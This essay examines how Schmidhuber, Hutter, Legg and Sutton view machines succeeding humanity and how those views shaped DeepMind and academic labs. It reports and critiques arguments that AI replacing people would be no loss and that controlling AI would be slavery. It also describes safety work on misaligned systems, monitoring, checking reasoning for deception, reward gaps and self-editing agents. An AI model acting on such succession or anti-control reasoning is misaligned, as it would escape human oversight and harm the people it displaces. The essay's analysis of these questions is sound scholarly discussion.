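Schmidhuber also has an answer for the dangerous years when the machines still depend on Earth. He said in 2024 that about 95 per cent of AI research aims to make people's lives easier, because companies can sell only what customers think is good for them. He also argued in an earlier podcast, *Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber*, that commercial incentives favour beneficial AI, according to its summary. If the market kept machines friendly until most of their industry was in space, they would become indifferent to people only when sparing us took few of their resources.

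Customers can influence only the machines that somebody sells. Schmidhuber says that AIs that set their own goals have existed in his laboratory for decades, and he expects them to become the smartest. He gives no reason why they couldn't outgrow their owners while the best factories are still on Earth. Among trillions of machines, some would probably have no interest in people, and any of those could use the sunlight that the others had left for us. The machines that still found us interesting would have to be willing and able to stop them.

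## Whether replacement by machines would be a loss

Machines could replace us as the main bearers of intelligence and civilisation without killing anyone. People who discuss this AI succession often fail to separate three claims: that it will happen, that nobody can prevent it, and that it would be good, or at least no tragedy. The first two are forecasts, and the third is a value judgement. The forecasts don't support the judgement, just as the fact that death is inevitable doesn't show that it is good.

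| | Machines will succeed us | Nobody can prevent it | It would be no loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber | Yes | Yes, more or less | Yes |
| Hutter | Yes, by default | Very difficult, perhaps already too late | Declines to say |
| Legg | Says only that people will probably die out eventually | Doesn't claim it | Doesn't claim it |

### Schmidhuber's cosmos

In his 2024 talk, Schmidhuber compared the rise of AI to the origin of life 3.5 billion years ago, when "chemistry became biology", and called it a privilege to witness the beginning. He thinks all of human civilisation will look like a flash in hindsight. He dates the first farmers to 13,000 years ago, about a millionth of the age of the universe, so on that scale the first farmer and the first builder of an AI lived at almost the same time.

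Schmidhuber expects the machines to cover the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years, travelling by radio at the speed of light, according to TelecomTV's *Moonshot*. Radio can carry a mind only to a place that already has a receiver, so slower probes would have to get there first. The far side of the Milky Way is roughly 75,000 light years away, and to reach it within 300,000 years the probes would have to average a quarter of the speed of light, including stops. Physics allows this, though nobody knows how to build such a probe. Schmidhuber gives the machines tens of billions of years to cover the whole visible universe, but space is expanding ever faster, so even a probe that left today at the speed of light could reach only about 5 per cent of the galaxies in it.

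Schmidhuber has long welcomed the prospect of machines replacing humans. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, he writes that as a boy he wanted to build an AI that would colonise the universe and expand "the realm of intelligence". *God Is Dead So They Are Building a New One* (Romero, 2023) quotes a 2012 talk in which he told his audience not to think of "us vs them" and to be content with humanity's role as a small stepping stone. The blog (Roughly) Daily quotes him as saying that humans won't play a significant role in spreading intelligence across the cosmos, "But that's OK."

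Schmidhuber's reason is that the universe "wants to make its next step towards high complexity", as he told TelecomTV. The universe doesn't want anything, so this amounts to the view that more complexity is better. If complexity means the length of the shortest description, as it does in universal AI, random noise is more complex than anything else of its size. A hundred million coin flips are more complex than the works of Shakespeare, which fit into fewer than 50 million bits. Schmidhuber probably means something closer to the new but learnable patterns that his curious agents look for. It is reasonable to value those, but people produce them too, and he would still have to explain why a universe with machines but no people would be no worse.

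### History converging in 2040

Schmidhuber also thinks that history may be speeding up towards a definite date. Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, written in 2006, started with computing. Wilhelm Schickard built a mechanical calculator in 1623. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer about two centuries later, and Gödel, Turing and Konrad Zuse laid the foundations of modern computing about a century after that. The World Wide Web followed in 1990, after another half-century. If the gaps keep halving, the series ends in

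$$1990 + 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + \dots = 2040 .$$

He calls this date Omega, and he found that the main events of human history fit it too. Counting back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years, they fall roughly at powers of two. Some of his entries are:

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BC | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 128 | 8200 BC | Agriculture |
| 64 | 3100 BC | Writing |
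| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment and first steam engines |
| 1 | 1960 | First commercial computers and spacecraft |
| 1/2 | 2000 | Personal computers, the Web and perhaps universal AI |
| 1/4 | 2020 | Left blank in 2006 |

Schmidhuber himself made the best criticism of this list. He was born in 1963, wanted to see Omega and couldn't expect to live long past 2040, so he warned that he might have picked events that suited him. A historian in 1525 could have done the same. Printing reached Europe around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. If the intervals had kept halving, history would have converged in 1540. Schmidhuber also suggested that people may give the last two lifetimes as much room in memory as the four before them. A history book written that way will always seem to speed up towards its own time. Schmidhuber (2012) repeated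 this doubt when he updated the paper.

Another problem with the 2040 date is that it depends on the last few entries. Schmidhuber allows each entry an error of a little over 10 per cent, which is about 1,000 years for agriculture and 500 for writing, so moving Omega to 2140 would hardly affect those entries. The two series also disagree about the next revolution, which the first puts in 2015 and the second in 2020. Either the success of deep learning in the early 2010s or the release of ChatGPT in 2022 could count as that revolution, and this flexibility makes the pattern hard to refute. *AI and the (Really) Big Picture* (2023) reports that in 2014 Schmidhuber extended the pattern back to the Big Bang, this time with each interval a quarter of the one before, and still got "2040 or so".

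Even a perfect fit would be evidence only about when something will happen. Tumours can grow at an accelerating rate too.

### What the survivors will say

In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber asks which values are "good" and answers, "The survivors will define this in hindsight, since only survivors promote their values." This is hard to dispute as a forecast of who will get to call their values good, but it doesn't answer his question of which values are good. In 1740 the philosopher David Hume complained about writers who move from what is to what ought to be without explaining how, and in 1903 G. E. Moore made a similar complaint about people who assumed that more evolved meant better.

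Suppose that a regime kills everyone who opposes it and convinces the survivors that this was right. If survivors decide what is good, the killings were good, but they would have been bad if the regime had lost. The rule is also useless to anyone who has to make a decision beforehand. Machines will approve of their own values whether they love music or stamps, so knowing that the winners will approve of themselves doesn't help someone choose which machines to build.

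Schmidhuber put "good" in quotation marks, and he may have meant only the forecast. He doesn't need the further step anyway. He could say he welcomes the machines because he values intelligence and knowledge and expects them to spread both. He would then be judging the future by the standards he holds today, as everyone must.

But then whether replacement would be a loss depends a great deal on which machines win. The competition Schmidhuber expects favours whatever goals help machines multiply, and a machine that only copies itself may do little science. He could reply that understanding the world helps a machine compete. This is plausible for physics and engineering, but much less so for the history of human civilisation, which he expects the machines to find fascinating.

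### Hutter on cheap lives

Hutter expects much the same competition in his virtual society, but he doesn't conclude that the winners' values are good. Suppose that only 1 per cent of the inhabitants want more computing power, and that they make 10 per cent more copies of themselves in each generation than the others do (both figures are invented). After $n$ generations, the ratio of resource-seekers to everyone else is

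$$\frac{1}{99}\times 1.1^{\,n},$$

so they make up more than 99 per cent of the population by the 97th generation, whatever the others cared about. Hutter says that this world will probably be neither heaven nor hell for its inhabitants, since the winners will enjoy the fight and the losers will hate it. They will limit their hostility only when that is in their own interest.

Hutter writes that what is desirable is subjective, and asks whether the "we" who judge it are all humans or only the species or government that is dominant at the time. He leaves the question open, while Schmidhuber's remark about survivors amounts to choosing the dominant species.

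He also predicts that individual lives will lose value well before any singularity. He thinks we value lives partly because they are hard to replace, and copying a person made of software should be as cheap as copying a file. Machines lowered the value of physical labour, and printing and then electronic files lowered the value of written knowledge. He expects governments to stop paying his salary once a digital version of him can do the same research almost for free. People with backups might take up dangerous hobbies, since they would lose only the time since their last copy in a fatal accident.

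These are forecasts of what people will value, not endorsements, though one sentence is harder to read as a forecast. He writes that if AIs are abundant or have backups, it "may be ethically acceptable" to freeze them, experiment on them or even kill them at will. He probably means that such a society would accept this, because he immediately predicts that laws against such experiments may never emerge. If he means it as a moral claim, it needs an argument, and he doesn't give one.

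Such an argument would have to treat abundance and backups separately. Hutter believes that copying a mind preserves the person, so somebody who dies with a backup from yesterday loses only a day, but somebody without one is gone, however many other people there are. The fact that more than eight billion people are alive today doesn't make murder more acceptable. Immanuel Kant wrote in 1785 that anything with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, whereas persons have a dignity that has no equivalent. Labour and files have a price in Kant's sense, so their history can't show that persons will matter less. It may still be a good guide to how people will behave, since slave owners put prices on persons for centuries. In *Hutter on Singularity*, Hanson notes that he too had said people value cheap life less.

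### A year or a million years

Legg told Kruel that human extinction would probably occur eventually, which sounds like resignation but commits him to very little. If the risk of extinction were one in 100,000 every year, the chance of extinction within a million years would be

$$1-(1-10^{-5})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 99.995\%.$$

Anyone who believes in even a small permanent risk has to agree with him. His lowest estimate of the chance of extinction within a year of badly built human-level AI is 5 per cent, which is still 5,000 times the yearly risk in this example.

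Legg said there was a big difference between human extinction within a year and extinction over a million years. The two differ in more than probability. Extinction within a year would kill everyone now alive. Over a million years, people might gradually change into something else through steps each generation chose, and the last members of our species might die of old age among descendants of another kind. Legg didn't describe any such future. Kruel had asked him about probabilities, and in his answer Legg didn't say whether a late extinction would be a loss.

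Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that a war that killed everybody would be far worse than one that killed 99 per cent of us, because most of the history of civilisation may still lie ahead. By this reasoning, the loss from an early extinction includes the million years that would have followed. A defender of succession can reply that machines would continue our civilisation. Legg probably wouldn't accept that this makes up for the loss, since he named AI as the risk that could do most damage to his long-term goals.

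### Sutton's defence of succession

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, gave a four-step argument for the first two claims when Patel asked him in *Richard Sutton* about succession.

1. Humanity has no government or consensus that could decide how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
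4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concluded that succession to AI or AI-augmented people is inevitable. Patel accepted all four steps, but the first is weaker than it looks. Governments that agreed on little else phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Superintelligence would be much harder to give up because whoever built it would expect to gain so much, but that difficulty supports Hutter's "very difficult (but not impossible)" better than it supports "inevitable". Succession to augmented humans also need not be a replacement.

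Sutton said that we can choose to see the machines as our offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. He counts designed beings as the fourth great stage of the universe, after dust, stars and planets with life. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

Patel answered that the Nazis were human too, and that kinship wouldn't make anyone comfortable giving them power. He wanted to give AI good values, as parents try to do with their children, without planning its whole life. Sutton doubted that there were universal values to teach, but he agreed that parents teach general principles, and added that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. This is hard to reconcile with his first argument, because if nobody can prevent succession, it will be imposed on everyone who doesn't want it.

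The comparison with children also makes the builders more responsible than Sutton allows. He told Patel that we make children without understanding how their intelligence works, whereas we'll understand the machines we design. The parents of a cruel son may just have been unlucky, but engineers who knowingly built a cruel machine couldn't blame luck, and it would be odd for them to feel proud. In *Richard Sutton*, Faggella interviewed him for a series on how to define and create a "worthy successor", which makes sense only if some successors would be unworthy.

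Sutton has also argued against controlling AI on the ground that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. WGBH's *The Ethics of the Singularity* (2015) likewise holds that machines with values of their own would be persons, and that imposing our values on them would be slavery. This is a serious objection to locking up or rewriting a finished mind that is a person, though respecting a free person doesn't require us to hand over our home. The objection is weaker against choosing a machine's goals before it exists, because there is nobody yet to enslave and the builders have to choose some goals. Even the machines in Schmidhuber's laboratory that invent their own experiments do so because he rewards them for learning.

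### Whether anyone would be there to enjoy it

If the machines feel nothing, their spread through the galaxy is worth much less. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared a future of brilliant but unconscious machines to a Disneyland without children.

Schmidhuber says that conscious machines already exist. In his account, such a machine has one neural network that acts on the world and a second that learns to predict the consequences. His simple programs of the early 1990s may meet this standard, but hardly anyone would accept any number of them as a replacement for humanity. Hutter is confident that any sufficiently high intelligence is conscious, whether it runs on neurons or silicon, and he defers to Chalmers for the arguments.

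Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job, so that her behaviour never changes. If her consciousness faded along the way, she would still insist that everything looked as bright as ever, which Chalmers finds very hard to believe. John Searle replied to arguments of this general sort that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anybody wet. Even if Chalmers is right, his argument covers only machines organised like a brain, and the machines that win a long competition for resources might be organised quite differently.

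Hutter suggests one possible universal value, the long-term survival of at least one conscious species that appreciates the universe around it. Schmidhuber's curious machines would meet this standard if they were conscious. It is a very low standard for a good future, because a single surviving human town would also meet it.

### Whether their gain could outweigh our loss

A utilitarian who adds up all the happiness in the universe might accept our extinction if the machines that replaced us were conscious, happy and a billion times more numerous. The philosopher Jan Narveson rejected this kind of reasoning in 1973, saying that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. On his view, existing people have a claim to go on living, but machines that don't exist yet have no claim to be built.

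Even a utilitarian has little reason to accept machines replacing people. Machines that had spread into space would lose almost nothing by leaving us our sunlight, so total happiness would almost certainly be higher with both machines and people than with machines alone, as long as our lives were worth living. Maximizing total happiness could justify giving the machines most of the universe, but not Earth as well.

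In "Why don't you care about the values of any entities", on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they have "broad cosmopolitan values" and expect AIs not to fulfil them. Their objection to succession by machines doesn't come from loyalty to our species. They and Schmidhuber might agree that a galaxy of happy, curious beings would be wonderful, but disagree about whether the machines we are likely to build would create one.

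Bernard Williams thought loyalty to our species was respectable in itself. He imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who concluded that the universe would be better off without us, and said the only question left would be which side you were on. Williams would have disagreed with Schmidhuber's advice not to think in terms of us and them.

Samuel Scheffler argued in 2013 that much of what we do matters to us because we expect other people to live after us. A cancer researcher would see less point in her work if humanity were about to die out, even if she and everyone she knew could live out their normal lives. Machines might carry on some human projects, such as physics, but her research would be of little use to them because they don't get cancer. Schmidhuber has wanted since his teens to build a scientist cleverer than himself and then retire, so machines could finish nearly everything he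 set out to do. He would lose much less if machines replaced people than would a couple saving for their grandchildren's education.

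## How the views shaped DeepMind, Hutter's group and Schmidhuber's laboratories

All three men have had years to act on their views, Legg as a cofounder of DeepMind, Hutter as a supervisor of students in Canberra, and Schmidhuber as the head of laboratories in Switzerland and Saudi Arabia. Legg, the most worried of the three, helped to build a large safety team, while Schmidhuber, the least worried, has done hardly any safety research. The influence of cofounders, owners and competitors sometimes explains these results better than the men's views do.

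### Legg's plan of 2009

In 2009, the year before he cofounded DeepMind, Legg wrote a blog post about how to fund safe AGI. His impression was that the Singularity Institute thought AGI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, aiming at a provably correct system, could be safe. He compared this to betting on one horse, "and a highly constrained horse at that", and thought it would almost certainly fail. He proposed a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm. It would

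- back several promising teams;
- drop teams that made no progress and pick up new ones with new ideas;
- develop general ideas about safety in the background;
- concentrate on making one team's design as safe as possible once that team made serious progress.

The plan fits what he later told Kruel about needing a concrete design before anyone could analyse its safety. Backing several teams also makes it more likely that the parent will own the one that succeeds. If each team has an independent 10 per cent chance of building AGI (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of five teams does so is $1-0.9^5$, or 41 per cent. But the plan's last step works only if the parent owns the winning team.

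Richard Ngo, a research engineer at DeepMind until 2020, told the podcast Manifold that the company was pursuing many research directions, including neuroscience and groups of interacting agents, and that Hassabis nudged people towards the ones he believed in. Ngo was also struck by how little work anyone did on language. He thought this was because the leaders believed that an intelligent machine had to learn by acting in a world, even a simulated one.

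When language models made serious progress, the leading team was at OpenAI, where Legg had no say over safety. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and five months later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain to catch up. Hassabis said that OpenAI and Microsoft had driven their tanks onto the lawn and that this was wartime, according to 虎嗅网's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel：AI发展需哲学视角与伦理框架* (2026), a Chinese article about one of the company's ethicists. Legg told TIME in 2023 that there was nothing special about how Google DeepMind was making its new model, Gemini, behave. He thought they might need more interesting techniques one or two generations later.

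His plan had called for a concentrated effort on safety at exactly the moment when a commercial company had most reason to hurry.

### Recruits and the safety team

Legg had told Kruel that the main obstacle to work on AGI risk was cultural, and at DeepMind he could try to change that culture. He often told job applicants how soon AGI might arrive and what could go wrong, partly to see how they reacted, because many people found the subject "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, told TIME that talking to him had made her worry about her children's future. By 2023 he had started an internal AGI community with about 600 members, a quarter of the staff.

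These conversations probably selected for people who could take AGI seriously, whether they feared it or were eager for it. Ngo remembered his DeepMind colleagues as people who might otherwise have been professors, and he found that OpenAI's staff generally took AGI more seriously.

Finding people to work on safety was harder. Legg recalled in his interview with Patel that DeepMind made its first safety hire in about 2013. The man had already published on the subject, but he agreed to work on it only part-time because he feared that giving up his other research would hurt his career. It's hard to explain the hire without the founders' beliefs, since no customer was asking for safety work at the time and it didn't help DeepMind win at video games.

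By April 2025 DeepMind had enough safety researchers to publish *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which has thirty authors, including Legg. They divide the dangers of AGI into misuse by people, misaligned systems that knowingly act against their developers' wishes, honest mistakes, and harms that arise from interactions among many people and systems. They concentrate on the first two. They propose to counter misuse by identifying dangerous capabilities, then restricting and monitoring access to them. For misalignment, they propose training the model well and adding safeguards that should limit the damage if the training fails. Developers could combine the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough to use.

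This is close to what Legg had wanted since 2008, because it starts from the kind of system that companies are building. Shah and colleagues also assume that AI will improve fairly continuously, without a sudden huge leap, so that researchers can learn from each generation of models. Legg's 2009 Halloween scenario included such a leap, which would make much of the experience that the approach relies on out of date.

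But companies without Legg have done much the same. Patel asked him in 2023 whether developers should commit to pausing or slowing down if their models reached certain capabilities before adequate safeguards were in place. Legg called this sensible but hard to write down, and said DeepMind was thinking about it. Anthropic had published such a policy that September, and OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Legg's views would have led DeepMind to adopt such a policy, but so would pressure to keep up with its competitors.

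### What Google promised

Peter Thiel contributed £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million, according to *DeepMind and Google*, an account of the struggle between the two companies. At a conference in 2009, Thiel had said that his biggest fear about the future was that the Singularity would take too long to come, a different worry from existential risk.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly on the condition that it create an ethics board. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* called this the stranger part of the story. If the board had real power, it would have been the founders' most important gain for AI safety from the sale. The Guardian asked repeatedly who was on it, what it discussed and whether it had met. In January 2016 Hassabis answered that the board had convened and was "progressing very well", but he said it was internal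 and discussed confidential matters, so outsiders could not tell whether it had ever stopped anything.

DeepMind's leaders then spent years seeking more independence. Their ideas included a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those used by charities. The talks failed, and in 2021 Hassabis told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review their work, according to Invezz's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (2021). Google had paid more than 500 million dollars for DeepMind and was still covering its losses, so it had little financial reason to give up control. The board might catch a careless project, but it was unlikely to overrule Google.

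The founders had also asked Google to keep their technology out of military use. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons, and in 2026 it agreed to let the American military use its models for any lawful government purpose. Alex Turner, who had argued that trained systems may not seek reward and was a core contributor to the 2025 safety paper, resigned. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary from that summer, discusses his account of trying and failing to prevent the agreement. It calls the episode a cautionary tale because Hassabis had sold the company on the condition that something like this wouldn't happen.

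The founders asked for these conditions because of their views, but what became of the conditions depended on who owned DeepMind. Legg's fear of extinction probably wasn't decisive even in the founders' decision to ask, since Hassabis and Suleyman wanted safeguards too, and a person can object to autonomous weapons without expecting AI to kill everyone.

### The founder and the race

Legg had already cofounded an AGI company when he warned Kruel about an arms race driven by secret panic. Critics say the company helped start the race he feared.

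In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. DeepMind was Google's best chance of being first. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI with others that December, and in 2021 several of its researchers left to found Anthropic, partly because they disagreed about safety. Each new company was meant to be safer than the one before, but it also added a competitor. Unlike the race Legg warned about, this one is mostly public and is driven at least as much by money as by panic. According to an article in 虎嗅网, Hassabis has admitted that such fierce commercial competition isn't what he planned, and that he had hoped to weigh each step more carefully.

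When Patel put a version of this criticism to him, Legg agreed that DeepMind had accelerated AI capabilities. He found it very hard to say by how much, because nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. He said that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had changed some people's minds about AI, but that the image-recognition contest ImageNet, which had nothing to do with DeepMind, had also attracted a lot of investment. He added that researchers about to publish an idea often find that somebody else has had nearly the same one. But he also thought that having a safety group at an AGI company had made safety a more respectable subject.

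Suppose that DeepMind brought AGI forward by $a$ years and a solution to the safety problem forward by $b$ years. The time available to prepare then changes by

$$b - a \text{ years}.$$

If AGI comes two years sooner and the solution to the safety problem comes one year sooner, the world has lost a year of time to prepare, even if every safety paper was useful. Legg's remark about ideas being in the air suggests that the speedup to AGI is small, but the speedup to safety might be small for the same reason, since other people could have hired safety researchers.

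Legg's difficulty recruiting people for safety work is a better defence. Many groups wanted to build better learning programs in 2013, but DeepMind could find only one part-time person to work on safety, so its safety work was probably harder to replace than its capabilities work.

Some of the work raised both numbers. In 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Legg, Jan Leike and Dario Amodei, who later ran Anthropic, taught a simulated robot to do backflips. A reward for a good backflip is hard to write down, so a person watched about 900 pairs of short clips and picked the better clip in each. The program learned a reward function from these choices and used it to train the robot. The researchers meant this as a step towards machines that do what people want. OpenAI later used the same method to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which made the race commercial.

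This makes it very hard for anyone, including Legg, to determine the sign of $b-a$. He was candid about the uncertainty, but one might have expected a founder who feared an arms race to think harder about it before starting the company.

### Calls for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. Researchers had been publicly resigning over the race to build systems they feared nobody could control. Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems. Hassabis replied that "the direction is correct" but that the details needed work, according to The Tribune's *Direction is correct*. He pointed to his earlier proposal for an American standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the one that supervises stockbrokers.

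Legg told the Financial Times that capabilities must not advance faster than safety controls and that slowing releases without pausing them was "worth considering" (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Neither his reply nor Hassabis's committed Google to slow down or to match Anthropic's offer. The criticism that Legg's caution doesn't bind his employer therefore still applies, though by then he and Hassabis had less control over Google's plans. Hassabis had stepped down as chief executive in August to become chair, according to *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind*.

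The new institute publishes essays about AGI, with Legg as managing editor and Hassabis and Google's James Manyika as his fellow directors. Curi (2026) reported in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* that they wanted a public debate because they thought society needed one to reach a consensus. In their launch essay, they name loss of control over self-improving systems as a danger. The institute says its articles aren't Google's official view, so the authors have some freedom, but Google can also easily ignore what they write.

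In one of the first essays, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argued that developers should keep AI reasoning readable so that people can check it for deception. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese news report, they saw a worrying decline in this transparency in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They thought competition might weaken companies' incentive to improve it. They also thought regulation could help, which is harder to propose than criticising a competitor because it would also apply to Google.

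Legg has also been preparing for AGI to go well. In January 2026 Google DeepMind advertised for a Chief AGI Economist to study "the future of scarcity and the distribution of power and resources", according to Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI*. The economist would report directly to Legg, according to DonanımHaber's *Google DeepMind*. Alex Imas became the company's director of AGI economics, and *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) evaluated eleven policies for coping with disruption from AGI.

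That October, Imas, Andrew Koh and Legg argued in *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026) that how soon AI transforms the economy depends on how well AI agents work together as well as on how skilled each one is. The economist Ronald Coase explained in 1937 that firms stop growing when organising more work themselves costs more than buying it from others. If machines could coordinate cheaply enough, Imas writes, firms could grow past this limit. He expects the effects to appear in wages before they appear in employment or market structure.

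This research follows from Legg's forecast that AGI is near and has very little to do with his fear of extinction, since someone who expected AGI soon and thought it completely safe would have even more reason to hire economists.

### Hutter's students

Hutter has never led a safety institute, yet a surprising number of people who studied or published with him now work on AI safety.

| | Connection with Hutter | Later work |
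|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Doctorate in Canberra, 2016 | Safety at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Tom Everitt | Doctorate in Canberra, 2018 | Safety at DeepMind |
| Michael Cohen | Studied in Canberra | Safety at Oxford and Berkeley |
| Daniel Filan | Studied in Canberra | Safety at Berkeley |
| Tor Lattimore | Doctorate in Canberra, 2014 | Mathematics of decisions under uncertainty, at DeepMind |
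| Joel Veness | Coauthor of MC-AIXI | Learning algorithms at DeepMind |

The list is incomplete, and a search for safety researchers will tend to overstate their share of the group. The group also trained people for other work, including Lattimore and Veness. David Silver, who also worked on the MC-AIXI paper, led the team that built AlphaGo. So people who worked on Hutter's theory contributed to both safety and capabilities research at DeepMind.

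DeepMind's safety research was still closely connected to Hutter in 2017, when eight of the company's researchers published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of tiny game worlds for testing whether a learning program behaves safely. Four of them (Leike, Everitt, Laurent Orseau and Legg) had studied or written papers with Hutter. In several of the worlds, the agent sees a reward but not the score that measures what the researchers really wanted, so it can earn full reward and still fail. Hutter's theory leaves open the same gap between reward and human wishes.

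AIXI helps to explain these careers because a student can take its formula, change the reward or let the agent alter its own code, and prove what happens. Before there were capable AI systems to experiment on, this was one of the few ways to do technical research on AI safety. But Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is just as precise, and it produced no comparable group of safety researchers. Leike's most influential safety work, which used human feedback to train simulated robots and later language models, also doesn't depend on AIXI.

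The availability of jobs explains where Hutter's students went better than it explains why they chose to study AI safety. Leike must have begun his doctorate around 2013, when DeepMind's first safety researcher still thought that working on safety full-time would damage his career. By the time Leike and Everitt finished, DeepMind was hiring, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had made the subject better known, and donors were funding it. DeepMind was then an obvious place to apply, since Legg, a former student of Hutter's, had cofounded it. Legg also recruited Hutter in 2019.

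Hutter's tolerance of students who worried about AI may matter most. Ngo said that when he was in England, people in machine learning thought even talking about AGI was ungrounded. Very few professors would supervise a doctorate on the goals of superintelligent machines, and Hutter, in Canberra, was one of them. He could do so without sharing the student's fears, because he clearly regarded the question as proper mathematics.

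Hutter's tolerance may also have attracted students who were already worried about AI risk. Asking them what they believed before they met him would help to settle this. If most were already worried, he gave them the freedom and methods to study the risk but didn't change their minds.

A research group that trains people doesn't determine how their later employers behave. In 2023 Leike became co-leader of OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI, and the company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by that point. He resigned in May 2024, writing that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic.

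### Schmidhuber's laboratories

Schmidhuber's laboratories have done a little safety research. Mark Ring was at IDSIA when he and Orseau wrote their 2011 paper on the delusion box. In 2015 Bas Steunebrink, a researcher at IDSIA, received one of 37 grants for work on safe AI from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks. Elon Musk provided most of the money for the grants.

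Steunebrink, Kristinn Thórisson and Schmidhuber published a result of this project, *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, in 2016. They thought that research on self-improving machines had focused too much on proving that a rewrite was safe and too little on where good rewrites would come from. Their machine would grow by adding many small pieces of knowledge from experience, while its teachers tested how well it understood each lesson. They hoped to raise a trustworthy and benevolent machine this way. This approach fits Schmidhuber's doubts about provably friendly AI, since it replaces proof with education. It fits less well with his view that the survivors of a competition will decide which values are good, because teachers must choose some values beforehand.

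Neither of Schmidhuber's later ventures seems to have had a research programme on catastrophic risk. In 2014 he and four others, including Steunebrink, founded NNAISENSE in Lugano, a company that sold AI for industry and aimed eventually to build a general-purpose AI. At KAUST he has returned to self-improving machines. His group there released the Huxley-Gödel Machine in 2025, a programming agent that edits its own code. It keeps a family tree of modified versions and favours those whose descendants do well, even if the versions themselves don't score best.

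The group made the code public. Publishing code for a self-improving AI was the first step in the recipe Schmidhuber gave Kruel, and his own laboratory has now taken that step. It has done so only on a small scale, because the agent changes the program around a language model but can't retrain the model. Its abilities are therefore still limited by the model, which another company built.

He also defends openness as a policy. In 2023 he signed an open letter from the German organisation LAION, which asked the European Parliament not to let its new AI law obstruct open-source research. The same year he dismissed a moratorium on AI research, saying that countries have different goals and wouldn't all take part, and that the research shouldn't stop anyway because nearly all of it is meant to help people. He has conceded that bad actors can use the same tools, but expects others to use them against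 the bad actors.

That reply is reasonable for fraud or surveillance, where defenders can often adapt. It works less well for threats like engineered pathogens, because defenders would have to stop every attack. It also doesn't address machines pursuing their own goals.

Schmidhuber's openness follows from his views, since there is little reason to keep code secret if nobody can prevent AI succession and it is no tragedy. But he would probably publish anyway. University researchers make their reputations by publishing, and he has argued for decades that other people fail to credit his early work, which he can show only because he published it. Open models also help laboratories that can't afford to train the largest ones. Yann LeCun has supported open AI just as strongly, although he expects people to remain in control of it.

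### Views against circumstances

| | View of the danger | Main sources of money | Places | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg's DeepMind | His number one risk | Investors, then Google | London | A large team |
| Hutter's group | Analysis without a forecast | University and research grants | Canberra | Many papers and several careers |
| Schmidhuber's laboratories | Welcomes the machines | Public funds, industry and a Saudi university | Lugano and Thuwal | A few papers |

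Ranking the three institutions by how much safety research they did gives the same order as ranking the three men by how worried they were. But there are only six possible orders, so unrelated rankings would match by chance one time in six. The match also depends on ranking Hutter as more worried than Schmidhuber, which was clearer after 2019 than before.

Money explains why DeepMind could pay for a large team, but not why a theory group in Canberra wrote more about safety than a well-funded centre at KAUST. Commercial ownership explains the fate of the ethics board, but not why the two universities differed as much from each other as either did from the company. Geography can't explain why Hutter's students worked on safety, because Canberra, unlike London, wasn't close to anything like Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

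The influence of Legg's cofounders is the hardest alternative explanation for DeepMind's safety work to rule out. Hassabis also thought AGI might be dangerous and had more authority than Legg over what DeepMind did. If Legg had stayed in academia, Hassabis might still have hired safety researchers, though perhaps later. Legg and DeepMind's first employee, Daan Wierstra, had both come from IDSIA, so people could leave the same laboratory with very different ideas about what to build and how carefully to build it.

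The institutions didn't create the views, at least, since Legg and Schmidhuber held theirs years before they had institutions to run.

Decisions in which someone's beliefs conflicted with his interests are better evidence than the ranking. DeepMind made one in 2013 when it hired someone to work on safety, which cost money and brought in none. Hutter made another while working for DeepMind, when he and Cohen suggested that governments could outlaw some powerful agents. Schmidhuber's beliefs and interests have nearly always both favoured building the machines and publishing the results, so we can learn little from his laboratories about how far he would go for his views.
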